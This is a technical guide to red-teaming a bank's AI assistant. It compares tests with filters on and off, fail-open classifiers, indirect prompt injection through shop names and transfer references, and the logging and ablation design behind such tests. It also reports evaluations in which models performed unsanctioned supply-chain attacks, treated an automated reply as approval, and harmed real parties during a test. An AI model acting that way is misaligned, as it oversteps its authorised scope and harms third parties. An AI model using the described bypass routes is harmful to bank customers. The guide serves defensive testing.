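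The bank's earlier test would have reported an end-to-end success rate of 0.2%, which is correct for the chat window. Reporting a separate reach rate for each entrance and listing the untested entrances would have warned the bank. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats document retrieval as a second input channel. It recommends loading a test document through the real pipeline and confirming that the search returns it before testing what the model does with it. It calls an untested route into the document store "a finding, not an assumption of safety".

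### Changes to the filters

A product team may loosen an intent classifier for good commercial reasons. If customers complain that the bank's assistant keeps asking them to rephrase, the team might lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40. The message asking for another customer's account details, which scored 0.41, would then reach the core model.

A new intent can have the same effect without any change to the threshold. Suppose the team adds a thirteenth intent, for questions about account details, and the same message gets a raw score of 3.5 for it. If the other twelve scores stay the same, their exponentials still add to 17.99, and the new intent's probability is

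$$\frac{e^{3.5}}{17.99+e^{3.5}} = 0.65$$

The message now clears the original threshold of 0.60. In practice, the team would probably retrain the classifier to add the intent, which would also shift the other scores.

The earlier test results give a rough estimate of the effect of such a change. Suppose 300 of the 900 payloads that the classifier stopped now get through. If the query rewriter neutralises 60% of them, as it did before, 120 reach the core model. If the core model follows 36% of those, and a quarter of the resulting attacks get past the downstream stages, about 11 more attacks succeed. The end-to-end rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.3%, even though the core model has not changed. The payloads that a new intent lets through may not be typical of those the classifier stopped, so the real increase could be larger or smaller.

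Replacing the classifier can let more or fewer payloads reach the core model. Two classifiers may sort customers' requests equally well but differ greatly on unusual text, which the team may not test before switching. Running the saved payloads through both classifiers would show the difference, and this takes little compute because it doesn't involve the core model.

A classifier can also stop working properly without being changed. Some classifiers read vectors produced by another model, and an update to that model can change the vectors. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a classifier for toxic comments. They trained it on vectors from small Qwen language models, then added random noise to the vectors without changing the classifier. AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A team monitoring the classifier's average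 confidence would have seen only a modest drop, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

The simulated change may have been much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula adds random noise of that size to each of roughly 900 coordinates. For a vector of length one, the noise has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{900} = 0.6$, which turns the vector by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real model updates may produce different kinds of change. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not how often updates cause such a collapse. A classifier that reads the text with its own fixed weights, such as the RoBERTa model that Rodrigues and Vas tested, doesn't have this weakness.

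Customers' language changes too, for example when a bank enters a new market and people start mixing two languages in one message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could notice such changes from a classifier's scores alone. The monitor compares the most recent scores with a saved reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

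$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat{F}_{\text{recent}}(x)-\hat{F}_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

where each $\hat{F}(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any score, and the monitor raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a set limit.

Leong tested four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased attacks and text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 messages on average. The delay varied by classifier, and for Singlish it averaged 32 messages with a small DeBERTa model and 94 with Llama Guard 3.

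These conditions made detection easy, because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor detected changes in the scores but did not measure whether the classifier had become less accurate. In a separate test with more varied harmless traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. At a bank that receives 100,000 messages a day, a few dozen attacks would hardly change the distribution of scores.

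The 0.2% result from an end-to-end test run before any of these changes would not reflect them. The bank can detect a change in its customers' messages by monitoring scores, but it needs labelled examples to check whether the classifier still handles those messages correctly. The examples need to include both ordinary requests and payloads, since a change that improves accuracy on one can reduce it on the other.

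### Filters that fail open

When a filter gives no verdict, the application can either let the request through (the filter "fails open") or block it (the filter "fails closed"). Microsoft's content filter on Azure, for example, fails open.

Failing open can be a reasonable choice for an intent classifier, since a short outage would otherwise shut the assistant down for every customer. The choice is harder to defend if the bank also relies on the classifier to stop attacks. Suppose the classifier times out on 1% of requests and the application then forwards them. If timeouts are independent, an attacker who sends the same payload 100 times has a probability of

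$$1-0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

of getting it past the classifier at least once. A tester who sends each payload once would see about ten timeouts in a thousand, or none at all if the system is less busy that day.

Some filters fail without any outage. Leong tested safety monitors built on reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they give a score. If the developer sets a low limit on output length, the model can use up the whole limit on reasoning and return an empty reply, which the monitoring software may then treat as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid scores in 100 attempts.

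The failures can also be more common for attacks than for ordinary messages. With o3, half of the harmless prompts received a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took a limit of 117 for half of the adversarial prompts to receive one. At a limit of 80, the monitor would therefore score most harmless prompts but fewer than half of the adversarial ones. A developer who tested the monitor only on ordinary messages could overestimate how well it works.

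The adversarial prompts differed from the harmless ones in both length and content, so Leong can't say which caused the gap. The figures are also somewhat provisional. Leong's paper lists nineteen corrections to its previous version, including one that lowered the adversarial figure from 154 tokens to 117.

The developer's choice of default determines whether a missing score lets an attack through. If the default means "safe", the log may show a normal approval. The bank can detect this risk by measuring the share of requests without a valid verdict, separately for ordinary messages and payloads. To calculate that share, the bank needs the application to record "no verdict" as a separate outcome.

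### When the back end limits the damage

A payload that reaches the core model does little harm if the back-end service blocks the action the model then attempts. The end-to-end success rate from the earlier formula is $e = r \times c \times d$. If the back end blocks every attempt at a certain action, $d$ is zero for that action, so $e$ is zero even if new wording or a looser classifier raises $r$ and $c$.

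If a payload causes the bank's core model to request another customer's transactions, for example, the service denies the request regardless of how the payload reached the model. An earlier end-to-end test would have found no successful attacks, and that result would still hold after the bank replaced its intent classifier. The tester might have credited the classifier, but the back end would have stopped the attack without it.

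The bank can check this without a language model. OWASP recommends sending forbidden tool calls directly to the access-control layer, and warns that rules written only in the system prompt don't reliably hold against injection. The result should stay valid until someone changes the service's code or permissions.

Stricter designs restrict the agent's actions more broadly, but they can make it slower and less able to complete ordinary tasks. CaMeL, one of the systems in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, runs the agent's actions through a special interpreter that applies a policy for each area of work. Its developers reported no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 53.6% of ordinary tasks. GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' runs. On two groups of tasks, CaMeL also took about 2.5 times as long as their firewall defence. They say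 that their staged attacks get past all existing defences, but their results for those attacks don't include CaMeL and so don't fully support the claim.

Permission checks work best against direct injection. A customer who takes over the assistant in their own session gains little, because the back end allows only what that customer could already do. With indirect injection, the attacker acts with the victim's permissions. A shop name containing injected instructions could make the core model open a dispute on the victim's behalf, which the authorisation service would accept if the amount were below the limit. It could also make the assistant give the victim a fraudster's phone number as the bank's helpline. The authorisation service would not check that attack, because it needs no tool call.

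## Whether to test with the filters on or off

When the bank's tester sent a thousand payloads through the chat window, 0.2% succeeded. When the tester bypassed the upstream stages, the core model followed 35% of the same payloads. Security specialists disagree about whether companies should test with the filters on or off. Some want every filter on, because attackers have to deal with the product as it is. Others want the filters off, because a test with them on reveals little about the core model.

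### The case for leaving the filters on

The AI Exchange, an online security guide from OWASP, tells testers to send prompt injections to the application's API rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the production filters and detectors. The model version, prompts, tools and permissions should also match production. To test indirect injection, developers may have to build a special interface that sends a payload along the same route as a real document or tool result.

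A test of the complete application can also cover defences that act after an attack succeeds. In OWASP's procedure, the owner may accept the risk of a successful attack if it triggers an alert and staff can respond quickly enough. A test of the core model alone produces no alerts, so it can't show whether anyone would notice the attack.

Mindgard, a company that tests AI products for customers, is more dismissive of attacks on models in isolation. *AI Security is Greater than Model Testing, It's an AppSec Problem* (2025) compares such attacks to attacks on a newly installed database that has no filters or access controls. A tester could find many weaknesses in the database, but developers would learn little about which to fix first, because they hadn't yet taken the usual precautions. Mindgard also claims that the great majority of ready-made jailbreaks are unlikely to work on real applications,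 because model providers patch the known ones and a system prompt written for one specific job is hard to get around.

Mindgard gives no figures for this claim, and it sells the kind of testing it recommends. The part about system prompts is the least convincing, because OWASP warns against relying on them. Even if most public jailbreaks fail, an attacker can write new ones, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' staged tests showed how much difference that can make.

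Mindgard's better argument is that the harm from an attack depends on the application. Mindgard quotes Willison's example of a translation app that an attacker tricks into talking like a pirate, which hurts nobody. The same trick becomes serious when the application can read confidential data or take actions. A success rate for the model alone doesn't distinguish between these two applications.

### What a test of the bare model gets wrong

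A bare model has no system prompt, tools or back-end service around it. Suppose two banks use the same core model, which follows 350 of 1,000 payloads. The first bank's downstream stages stop three quarters of the resulting attacks, so about 88 succeed even with the upstream stages bypassed. The second bank's developers forgot to add a check on who owns an account, so all 350 succeed. A test of the bare model gives 35% for both banks. This result overstates the first bank's exposure by a factor of four and does not reveal that strangers can read the transactions of the second bank's customers.

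The bare model also has no tool for opening disputes, so the tester can judge only its text and can't see whether it would open a forbidden one.

The bank's direct test avoids most of these problems. It bypasses the intent classifier and the query rewriter, but the core model keeps its system prompt and tools, and the back-end service still checks every action. Mindgard's database comparison therefore applies much less to this kind of test. Mindgard says it objects only to treating every successful attack on a model as a catastrophe, not to testing models.

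### The case for switching filters off

OWASP also recommends testing parts of the application in isolation. Testers send forbidden tool calls directly to the access-control layer, and they query the document index with different users' credentials to check which passages come back. If the search returns a passage that the user has no right to see, OWASP counts it as a failure even if the model later doesn't use the passage, because the data has already crossed a boundary it shouldn't have.

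These tests remove the core model rather than the filters, because a cautious model can hide a missing permission check, just as a strict intent classifier can hide a weak model. If the tester sends everything through the chat window, the bank may not find out that its document search ignores permissions until it switches to a model that quotes whatever it receives.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* similarly divides the work into model, implementation, system and runtime evaluation. For the bank, model evaluation would cover the core model's own behaviour, and implementation evaluation would cover the prompts and filters around it. System evaluation would extend to the back-end service and other connected software, and runtime evaluation to the assistant in use by real customers and staff. A single test through the chat window touches all four but can't replace model evaluation, because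 most payloads never reach the core model.

Testing a component in isolation can mislead if the component never worked properly. OWASP advises testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. Otherwise they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that a developer forgot to switch on.

### A government test with the classifiers off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AISI tested whether the model would attack systems that were off limits. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the prompt asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra couldn't harm any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers are designed to block such attacks, but AISI ran the test without them to measure "what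 the model attempts with no interventions".

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

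The 29.2% measures what Astra tends to do if nothing stops it. It doesn't estimate how often the public version would complete such an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to prevent such attacks. It also isn't a direct success rate in the sense used for the bank, because nobody was trying to trick Astra with a payload.

The figure also depends on the details of the simulation. Astra often requested permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

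Active classifiers could have hidden the difference between the models. If they had stopped 99% of the attacks that each model would otherwise have completed, the attack completion rates would have been about 0.29% for Astra and 0.06% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 300 runs of each model, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing no completed attacks from either. A tester who saw none could have concluded that the two models were equally safe.

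"Filters off" can mean different things in different tests. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models named in the title broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had again disabled the models' cyber safeguards, but the network still had automated protection on its computers, though no security team to respond to an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Readers therefore need to know which safeguards the tester disabled, and whether they belonged to the model or to its target.

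Removing safeguards can also make the test dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation on models with live internet access and no cyber classifiers. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the testing systems, and staff discovered that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two such actions. Willison writes that most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and calls them "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing classifiers. At the bank, a direct test on the live system could open real disputes on customers' accounts, so it should run on a copy of the application with invented customers.

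### Scanning behind a firewall

Website owners have argued for years about the same question with web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. If a security scanner has to go through the firewall, a clean report may show only that the firewall blocked the scanner.

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets security rules for companies that handle card payments, requires regular scans of their internet-facing systems by approved vendors. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) defines a passing scan as one that reports no vulnerabilities ranked "medium" or "high". Under older Council procedures, quoted by the scanning company Qualys, companies were to configure their intrusion prevention systems to accept traffic from the scanner's address. If they couldn't, the scan was to start from a place where those systems wouldn't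 interfere. The standard's own guidance, reproduced by WithPCI, leaves the vendor and the customer to work out how to handle interference.

Scanning companies don't treat a blocked scan as a pass. Tenable's *PCI DSS Compliance* (2018) calls the result of such a scan "insufficient to certify this server". Detectify's *Scan Results & Compliance* lists firewall interference, alongside vulnerabilities, as a reason to fail the scan. By either standard, the 900 payloads that the bank's intent classifier stopped could not count as passes for the core model.

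There is also a case for scanning through the firewall. Trustwave's *How Should WAFs Handle Authorized Vulnerability Scanning Traffic* asks why a scanner should avoid an obstacle that an attacker would have to face. If the scanner gets through, the owner learns that the firewall's rules need work. A company can therefore have good reasons to run both scans.

However, the comparison with chained applications fails in several ways. The card rules deal largely with a firewall that recognises the scanner. Coalfire's *Scan Interference* (2019) explains that once a protection system flags the scanner as an intruder, the scanner can no longer reach the customer's systems. Its first example is a device that drops harmless packets. The resulting report misrepresents even the defended website, because an attacker at a new address would see much more of it.

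The bank's intent classifier scores a message the same way whoever sends it, so the filtered test fairly represents how the chat window handles those payloads. Scan interference more closely resembles a model provider rerouting a suspicious account to a weaker model, since an attacker with a new account might still get the stronger one.

Bypassing the bank's query rewriter changes the text that the core model receives. Firewall scans generally don't have this problem, because a website usually receives the same request whether or not a firewall has inspected it.

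The pass mark for a vulnerability scan doesn't suit a direct test of the core model either. A scanner mostly looks for known flaws, which are present or absent and which the owner can often patch. But a core model follows some share of attack payloads, so a long enough test will probably find a few that work. If the bank required a direct test to produce no serious findings, it might never be able to use any model.

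The card rules' process for disputing findings would work well for the bank. PCI SSC lets a scanning vendor's customer dispute a finding on the ground that other controls reduce or eliminate the risk, and tells the vendor to consider that customer's own systems rather than general assumptions. The weakness is recorded before anyone argues about whether it matters. The bank could record that its core model sends requests for other customers' transactions, then point out that the back-end service denies them all. Its defence would be much weaker if it could only point to the intent classifier, which nobody maintains as a security control.

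### Weaknesses that nobody can reach

The strongest reason to ignore the bank's 35% is that it may seem wasteful to worry about what the core model would do with a payload if no attacker can get one to it. Every large program contains code that would be dangerous if strangers could run it, and developers usually deal with this by keeping strangers out. A team that tried to fix every weakness behind a working barrier would never finish, and would have less time for the attacks that succeed today.

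The usual reply is defence in depth, the practice of building several layers of protection on the assumption that any one of them may fail. How much an inner layer matters depends on how often the outer ones fail. Suppose that the bank's upstream stages work as measured most of the time, but let a share $u$ of payloads through untouched. Some of these might arrive during an outage, for example, or through a new entrance. With the direct success rate $D$ and the share $d$ of followed payloads that get past the downstream stages, the end-to-end rate becomes

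$$e = (1-u)\,e_{\text{on}} + u\,D\,d$$

Here $e_{\text{on}}$ is the 0.2% from the filtered test. If $d$ is still 25%, $D\,d$ is 8.75%, about 44 times as high. If $u$ is 1%, the end-to-end rate rises from 0.2% to 0.29%. If $u$ is about 2.2%, half of all successful attacks come from payloads that bypassed the upstream stages. An attacker who finds the gap will send every payload through it, and the rate will then be 8.75%.

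The strength of the objection depends on how sure the bank can be that a weakness will stay out of reach. The objection is quite persuasive when the barrier is a fixed rule in the back-end service, but much less so when it is a classifier that the product team may retrain next month. Dedicated security filters are better barriers than such a classifier, but they can fail too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

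A weakness can also be harmless by itself but useful to an attacker when combined with another. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

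This case supports recording weaknesses that seem unreachable, but it doesn't show that a test without filters would have been better. CAISI attacked the released product, having learned about the architecture through early access. Its testers needed to understand the separate parts and see how they worked together. One case also doesn't show how often seemingly unreachable weaknesses become exploitable, since companies have little reason to write about the ones that never do.

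Of the 350 payloads that succeeded in the direct test, the bank can start with the 88 or so whose effects would also get past the downstream stages. These are more urgent because only the upstream filters prevent them from causing harm.

### Which decision needs which test

To decide whether to release its assistant, the bank mainly needs a test with the filters on. If it expects 500 attacks a month through the chat window and the end-to-end success rate is 0.2%, about one a month would succeed, assuming the attackers' payloads resemble the tester's. The bank may accept that if the result is an unwanted dispute over a small payment, but probably not if the attack exposes a stranger's account history. OWASP similarly judges a test by how severe the harm is and how likely someone is to send the attack, and warns against dismissing a serious outcome because it was rare in testing.

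To choose between two core models, the tester should bypass the upstream stages and send both models the same payloads, with the bank's prompts and tools in place. The 40 payloads that reached the model in the filtered test are too few for a reliable comparison. If the bank later changes the prompts or tools, it will have to repeat at least some of the direct test.

Choosing which controls to improve requires both kinds of test. Suppose the bank can afford only one of three improvements, each of which would halve a different share.

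| Improvement | Success rate with upstream stages on | Success rate with upstream stages bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 8.75% |
| Half as many payloads get through the upstream stages | 0.1% | 8.75% |
| The core model follows half as many payloads | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Half as many attacks get past the downstream stages | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The three improvements look equally good when tested with the filters on. But a better upstream filter does nothing against an attack that bypasses it, while the other two improvements still halve the attack's success rate. New rules in the back-end service may be the most attractive of the three, because the bank can write them itself but can't retrain a model that it rents.

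Model developers make similar decisions on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model Astra found flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control of it. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, then set out the safeguards such a model needs against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Knowing what a model can do helps a developer decide how strong the safeguards must be, but the developer has to test with them switched on to find out whether they are strong enough.

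## How to test the whole stack and report the result

One team can test the bank's assistant in a single project by running the same payloads with the filters on and off. Much of the work comes before the team sends the first payload, because a wrong setting in the test copy or a gap in the logs can make thousands of runs useless.

### Permission, a test copy and harmless tools

The team needs written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates, and a contact who can stop the test at any hour. The bank can't give this permission on behalf of its core model's provider. The provider's monitors may also flag the test account and send its requests to a weaker model, so the bank should clear the test with the provider first. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends a mixed team of AI engineers and cybersecurity specialists. Someone from the bank's product team that runs the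 intent classifier should join them, because that person knows which changes are coming.

The team runs the tests on a staging copy, a separate installation of the application with invented customers. The copy should match the live product, and the team can check this easily by sending the same fifty harmless messages to both and comparing the classifier scores. If a message scores 0.80 on the live product and 0.65 on the copy, the two classifiers differ, and the reach rate measured on the copy may be wrong for the live product.

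The copy's tools should have no real effects. The dispute tool, for example, can write to a test ledger. Developers should put this ledger behind the existing authorisation check. If they replaced the whole back-end service with a dummy that accepts everything, every forbidden call would look like a completed attack. They also need a barrier between the copy and the internet, as AISI's July incident showed.

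### A map of entrances and stages

Next, the team lists every way that text can reach the core model. OWASP includes user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. For each entrance, the team should record who can write there and which stages the text passes through. The bank's map might look like this:

| Entrance | Who can write there | Stages before the core model |
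|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Signed-in customer | Intent classifier, query rewriter |
| Shop name on a transaction | The shop | None |
| Reference on an incoming transfer | Anyone who sends the customer money | None |
| Call-centre software (planned) | Staff, who may paste in a customer's words | None |

Developers may overlook the third row because they tend to think of a transfer reference as the bank's own data. The map should also include the provider's content filter, even though the bank doesn't run it, because it may cover all four entrances.

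Architecture diagrams go out of date, so the team should compare the map with the logs of a few real requests. When several teams maintain the software, the logs fairly often include a stage that isn't in the diagram. The unlisted stage may be a cache that answers repeated questions without calling the core model, so repeating a payload would not test the model a second time.

### What each stage should log

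Every request needs an identifier that each stage copies into its log. Otherwise the team has to match entries by time or wording, and the rewriter changes the wording. Each stage should record the text it received, its verdict, the score and threshold behind the verdict, the version of its model or rules, and the text it passed on.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for this kind of record. A trace covers one request and consists of spans, one for each operation, which share the trace's identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the details of model calls, document searches and tool calls. The table shows the names most useful in a security test.

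| What the team needs to know | OpenTelemetry attribute |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Text the core model received | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Text the core model wrote, before any filter | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Why the model stopped writing | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| What the model asked a tool to do | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
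| What the tool returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Search query and documents found | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Timeout or other failure | `error.type` |

By default, software that follows these conventions should not record prompts, outputs or the developer's instructions, because they are often long and sensitive. A team that tests with the default settings may therefore get logs that include every model's name but none of the text. OpenTelemetry suggests recording the full text in environments such as pre-production, which suits a staging copy with invented customers. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace.

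The log can still miss some details. The software may have an option to shorten long messages, which could cut the instruction out of the record of a long document. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, and the team should turn sampling off during a test. The field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, so it may be empty if the back-end service denies the call. The developers have to record the denial separately, or the team won't be able to tell a contained attack from a broken tool in the log.

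The conventions suit filters less well than models. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation event with a name, a score, a label and an explanation. The event is meant for judgements of a model's output, so testers who use it to record the intent classifier's verdict on a customer's message are adapting it. A Python library from Microsoft suits filters better because it gives each safety check its own span, with the decision, the reason for it and any risk scores. It can also record the text before and after the check, and several checks can appear under the operation they protect. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds the name and version of the policy that triggered the finding.

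Neither that interface nor the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a dedicated field for a filter's threshold. The bank has to add its own, because a score of 0.41 means little if nobody knows whether the threshold that day was 0.40 or 0.60.

The standard names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The team should note which version it used, or testers may later search the logs for outdated field names.

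OWASP also recommends checking that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. The bank's core model has no tool that writes to its logs, but an agent with file system access might be able to change them.

### Marked control requests

Before sending any payloads, the team should send harmless requests, each with a unique marker that it can recognise at every stage. The query rewriter might drop a random code as irrelevant, so the team could instead give an invented customer a payment of an unusual amount, such as £38.17, and ask the assistant about it. The rewriter has to keep the amount for the request to make sense, so the amount should appear in the classifier's log, the rewritten request, the core model's input and the reply. If it is missing from one log, the team has found a logging fault or an unknown route through the application.

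The tests should include some control inputs that the stack is expected to block or redact. The intent classifier should stop an off-topic question, and the back-end service should deny a direct request for another customer's transactions. Given a prepared reply with a full card number, the output filter should leave only four digits. The team should also check the grader by giving it a few dozen records with known outcomes, including a forbidden dispute followed by a polite apology, and seeing whether it labels them correctly.

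The team should repeat a few controls throughout the test, perhaps after every fifty payloads. If one fails, the results since the last successful control are inconclusive, because a stage may have been down or the provider may have started rerouting the account.

If a harmless control message arrives, the route works, but attack payloads may still be blocked along the way. The control passes the intent classifier because it is about a card payment, so the share of controls that arrive can't be used to estimate the payloads' reach rate.

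### Payloads that fit the application

Public attack lists are a reasonable start, but most of their entries have nothing to do with a bank. OWASP advises testers to tailor attacks to the application's context and to what happens after the model answers. It also suggests setting aside attacks whose success the owner would accept, but keeping them in case the owner's view of the risk changes. The bank might set aside attempts to make its assistant write a rude poem.

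The team should start with the effects the bank forbids, such as disclosing another customer's transactions or disputing a payment the shop has already refunded, and then write payloads designed to cause each one from within an ordinary task. OWASP recommends pairing each payload with a way to detect success, and it prefers to check for effects on other software in that software rather than in the model's output. A forbidden dispute would appear as an entry in the test ledger. To detect a disclosure, the team has to read the tool result as well as the reply, because the assistant may fetch the data without showing it.

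The mix of payloads strongly affects the reach rate. Suppose half of the bank's 1,000 payloads are off-topic, and 1% of the off-topic payloads and 7% of the on-topic ones reach the core model. The overall reach rate is 4%, but a set of only on-topic payloads would have given 7% with the same filters. The report should therefore give the rate for each group.

Attacks that take several messages need a separate test. OWASP warns that resistance to single messages doesn't predict how a model behaves over a long conversation. The intent classifier may also treat the fifth message differently from the first. In this test, the team should count conversations rather than messages, because one conversation can contain nine harmless messages and one forbidden request.

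### Components first, then the stack, then ablations

The team should test each component alone before testing the full stack. The intent classifier and query rewriter can process all the payloads in minutes, and a person can read a sample of the rewritten requests to check whether the instructions survived. The team can send forbidden tool calls directly to the back-end service and prepared replies to the output filter. These tests are quick, and they often expose a broken component that would make the results of a long test hard to interpret.

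The full stack comes next, followed by ablations. If $k$ stages can each be on or off, every new stage doubles the number of possible settings, which makes

$$2^k$$

in total. The bank could switch off four stages, namely the classifier, the rewriter, the authorisation check and the output filter. That gives 16 settings. With 1,000 payloads and five runs of each, the team would have to run 80,000 tests.

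A practical approach is to test the full stack, then turn off each stage in turn, and finally turn off all the upstream stages together. With four stages, this takes 6 settings instead of all 16 possible combinations, and with ten stages, 12 instead of 1,024. The last setting is necessary because two filters may catch the same attacks, in which case turning off only one would change almost nothing and both would look useless. The team can also turn off other pairs that it suspects overlap.

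The bank can also skip full runs with authorisation switched off, because direct calls to the back-end service show more clearly which requests the service accepts. Testing the output filter on its own may be enough for now, since it stopped none of the bank's attacks.

Testers also need to define what "off" means for each component. The query rewriter may require an intent label, so with the classifier off, the application can forward the highest-scoring label, however low its score. With the rewriter off, the core model should still receive the session data that the rewriter normally adds. Otherwise the payloads might fail because the model lacks the data to identify which card the customer means.

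One run can sometimes test the stack both with and without the intent classifier's blocking. If the classifier only allows or blocks messages, it can run in shadow mode, in which it records its verdict but doesn't act on it. The team can then check how the core model handled the payloads that the classifier would have passed. This doesn't work for the rewriter, which changes the text, or for later messages in a conversation, because a real block would have changed what came next.

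### Documents and tool results

Indirect payloads should enter the copy the way an attacker would deliver them. OWASP suggests a wiki edit, a shared drive or a comment on a support ticket. At the bank, the team can register an invented shop with the payload in its name in the payment simulator, then let the name pass through the normal transaction feed. That feed may shorten long names or remove certain characters, so if the team pasted the payload straight into the core model's prompt, it might report an attack that no shop could carry out.

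For applications with document search, OWASP recommends placing payloads in documents that realistic questions are likely to retrieve, and some in less relevant documents, because a second ranking step can bring up unexpected passages. If the planted document always ranks first, the test measures the core model fairly well but exaggerates the risk to users. The team should report how often the search returned the document separately from how often the model followed the payload.

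The team also has to remove its documents afterwards. OWASP recommends checking that a deleted document disappears from the index and from any cache. This check is a useful test in itself, because if deletion fails, a document planted by a former employee could also remain in use.

### Repeats, sample sizes and harmless requests

The team should run each payload several times. If a payload works one time in five, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and all five runs miss it 33% of the time. OWASP asks for the observed reproduction rate with each finding, such as "two of five runs", instead of a single pass or fail. The team should still test new payloads, because runs of the same payload aren't independent.

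The number of payloads to submit depends on the share that reaches the core model. Suppose the bank wants to show with 95% confidence that the model follows fewer than 1% of the payloads that reach it. To support that claim, 299 payloads have to reach the model and none can succeed. At a reach rate of 4%, that takes about 7,500 submissions through the chat window. Sending payloads directly to the model takes only 299, but it measures the direct success rate instead.

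Each setting also needs a set of harmless requests, which OWASP recommends for checking detectors for false positives. The set should include difficult cases, such as a message from a customer who reports a scam and quotes the fraudster's instructions at length, which can look very much like an attack. If the full stack refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false positive rate is 3%, with an interval from about 2% to 4%. The bank can then weigh those refusals against the attacks that each stage stops.

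### The bank's ablation

The bank's team now sends the same 1,000 payloads through the stack in three settings. It also sends 100 forbidden calls directly to the back-end service.

| Setting | Reached the core model | Core model followed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stack | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Classifier off | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |
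| Classifier and rewriter off | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |
| Back end alone | – | – | 25 of 100 calls accepted (25%) |

The intent classifier makes the largest difference. Removing it raises completed attacks from 2 to 25, and the intervals for the two rates (0.06–0.7% and 1.7–3.7%) don't overlap. So the bank currently gets most of its protection from a stage that the product team could loosen next month. The second row also approximates the results of a classifier outage if the application forwarded messages without a verdict.

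The query rewriter lets through 40% of the payloads it receives in both of the first two settings (40 of 100 in the full stack and 400 of 1,000 without the classifier). For these payloads, at least, it works about equally well on the ones the classifier passes and on the full set.

The core model follows 20% of the payloads it receives in the full stack and 25% with the classifier off. This difference could easily be chance, because the first figure comes from only 40 payloads. The rise to 35% without the rewriter is too large to be chance. The rewriter may remove the stronger payloads, or it may weaken the ones it lets through. The team can find out which by looking up the 400 payloads that survived rewriting and counting how many the model followed in their original wording. A count of about 100 would mean that rewriting didn't weaken them, while 140 would mean that it did.

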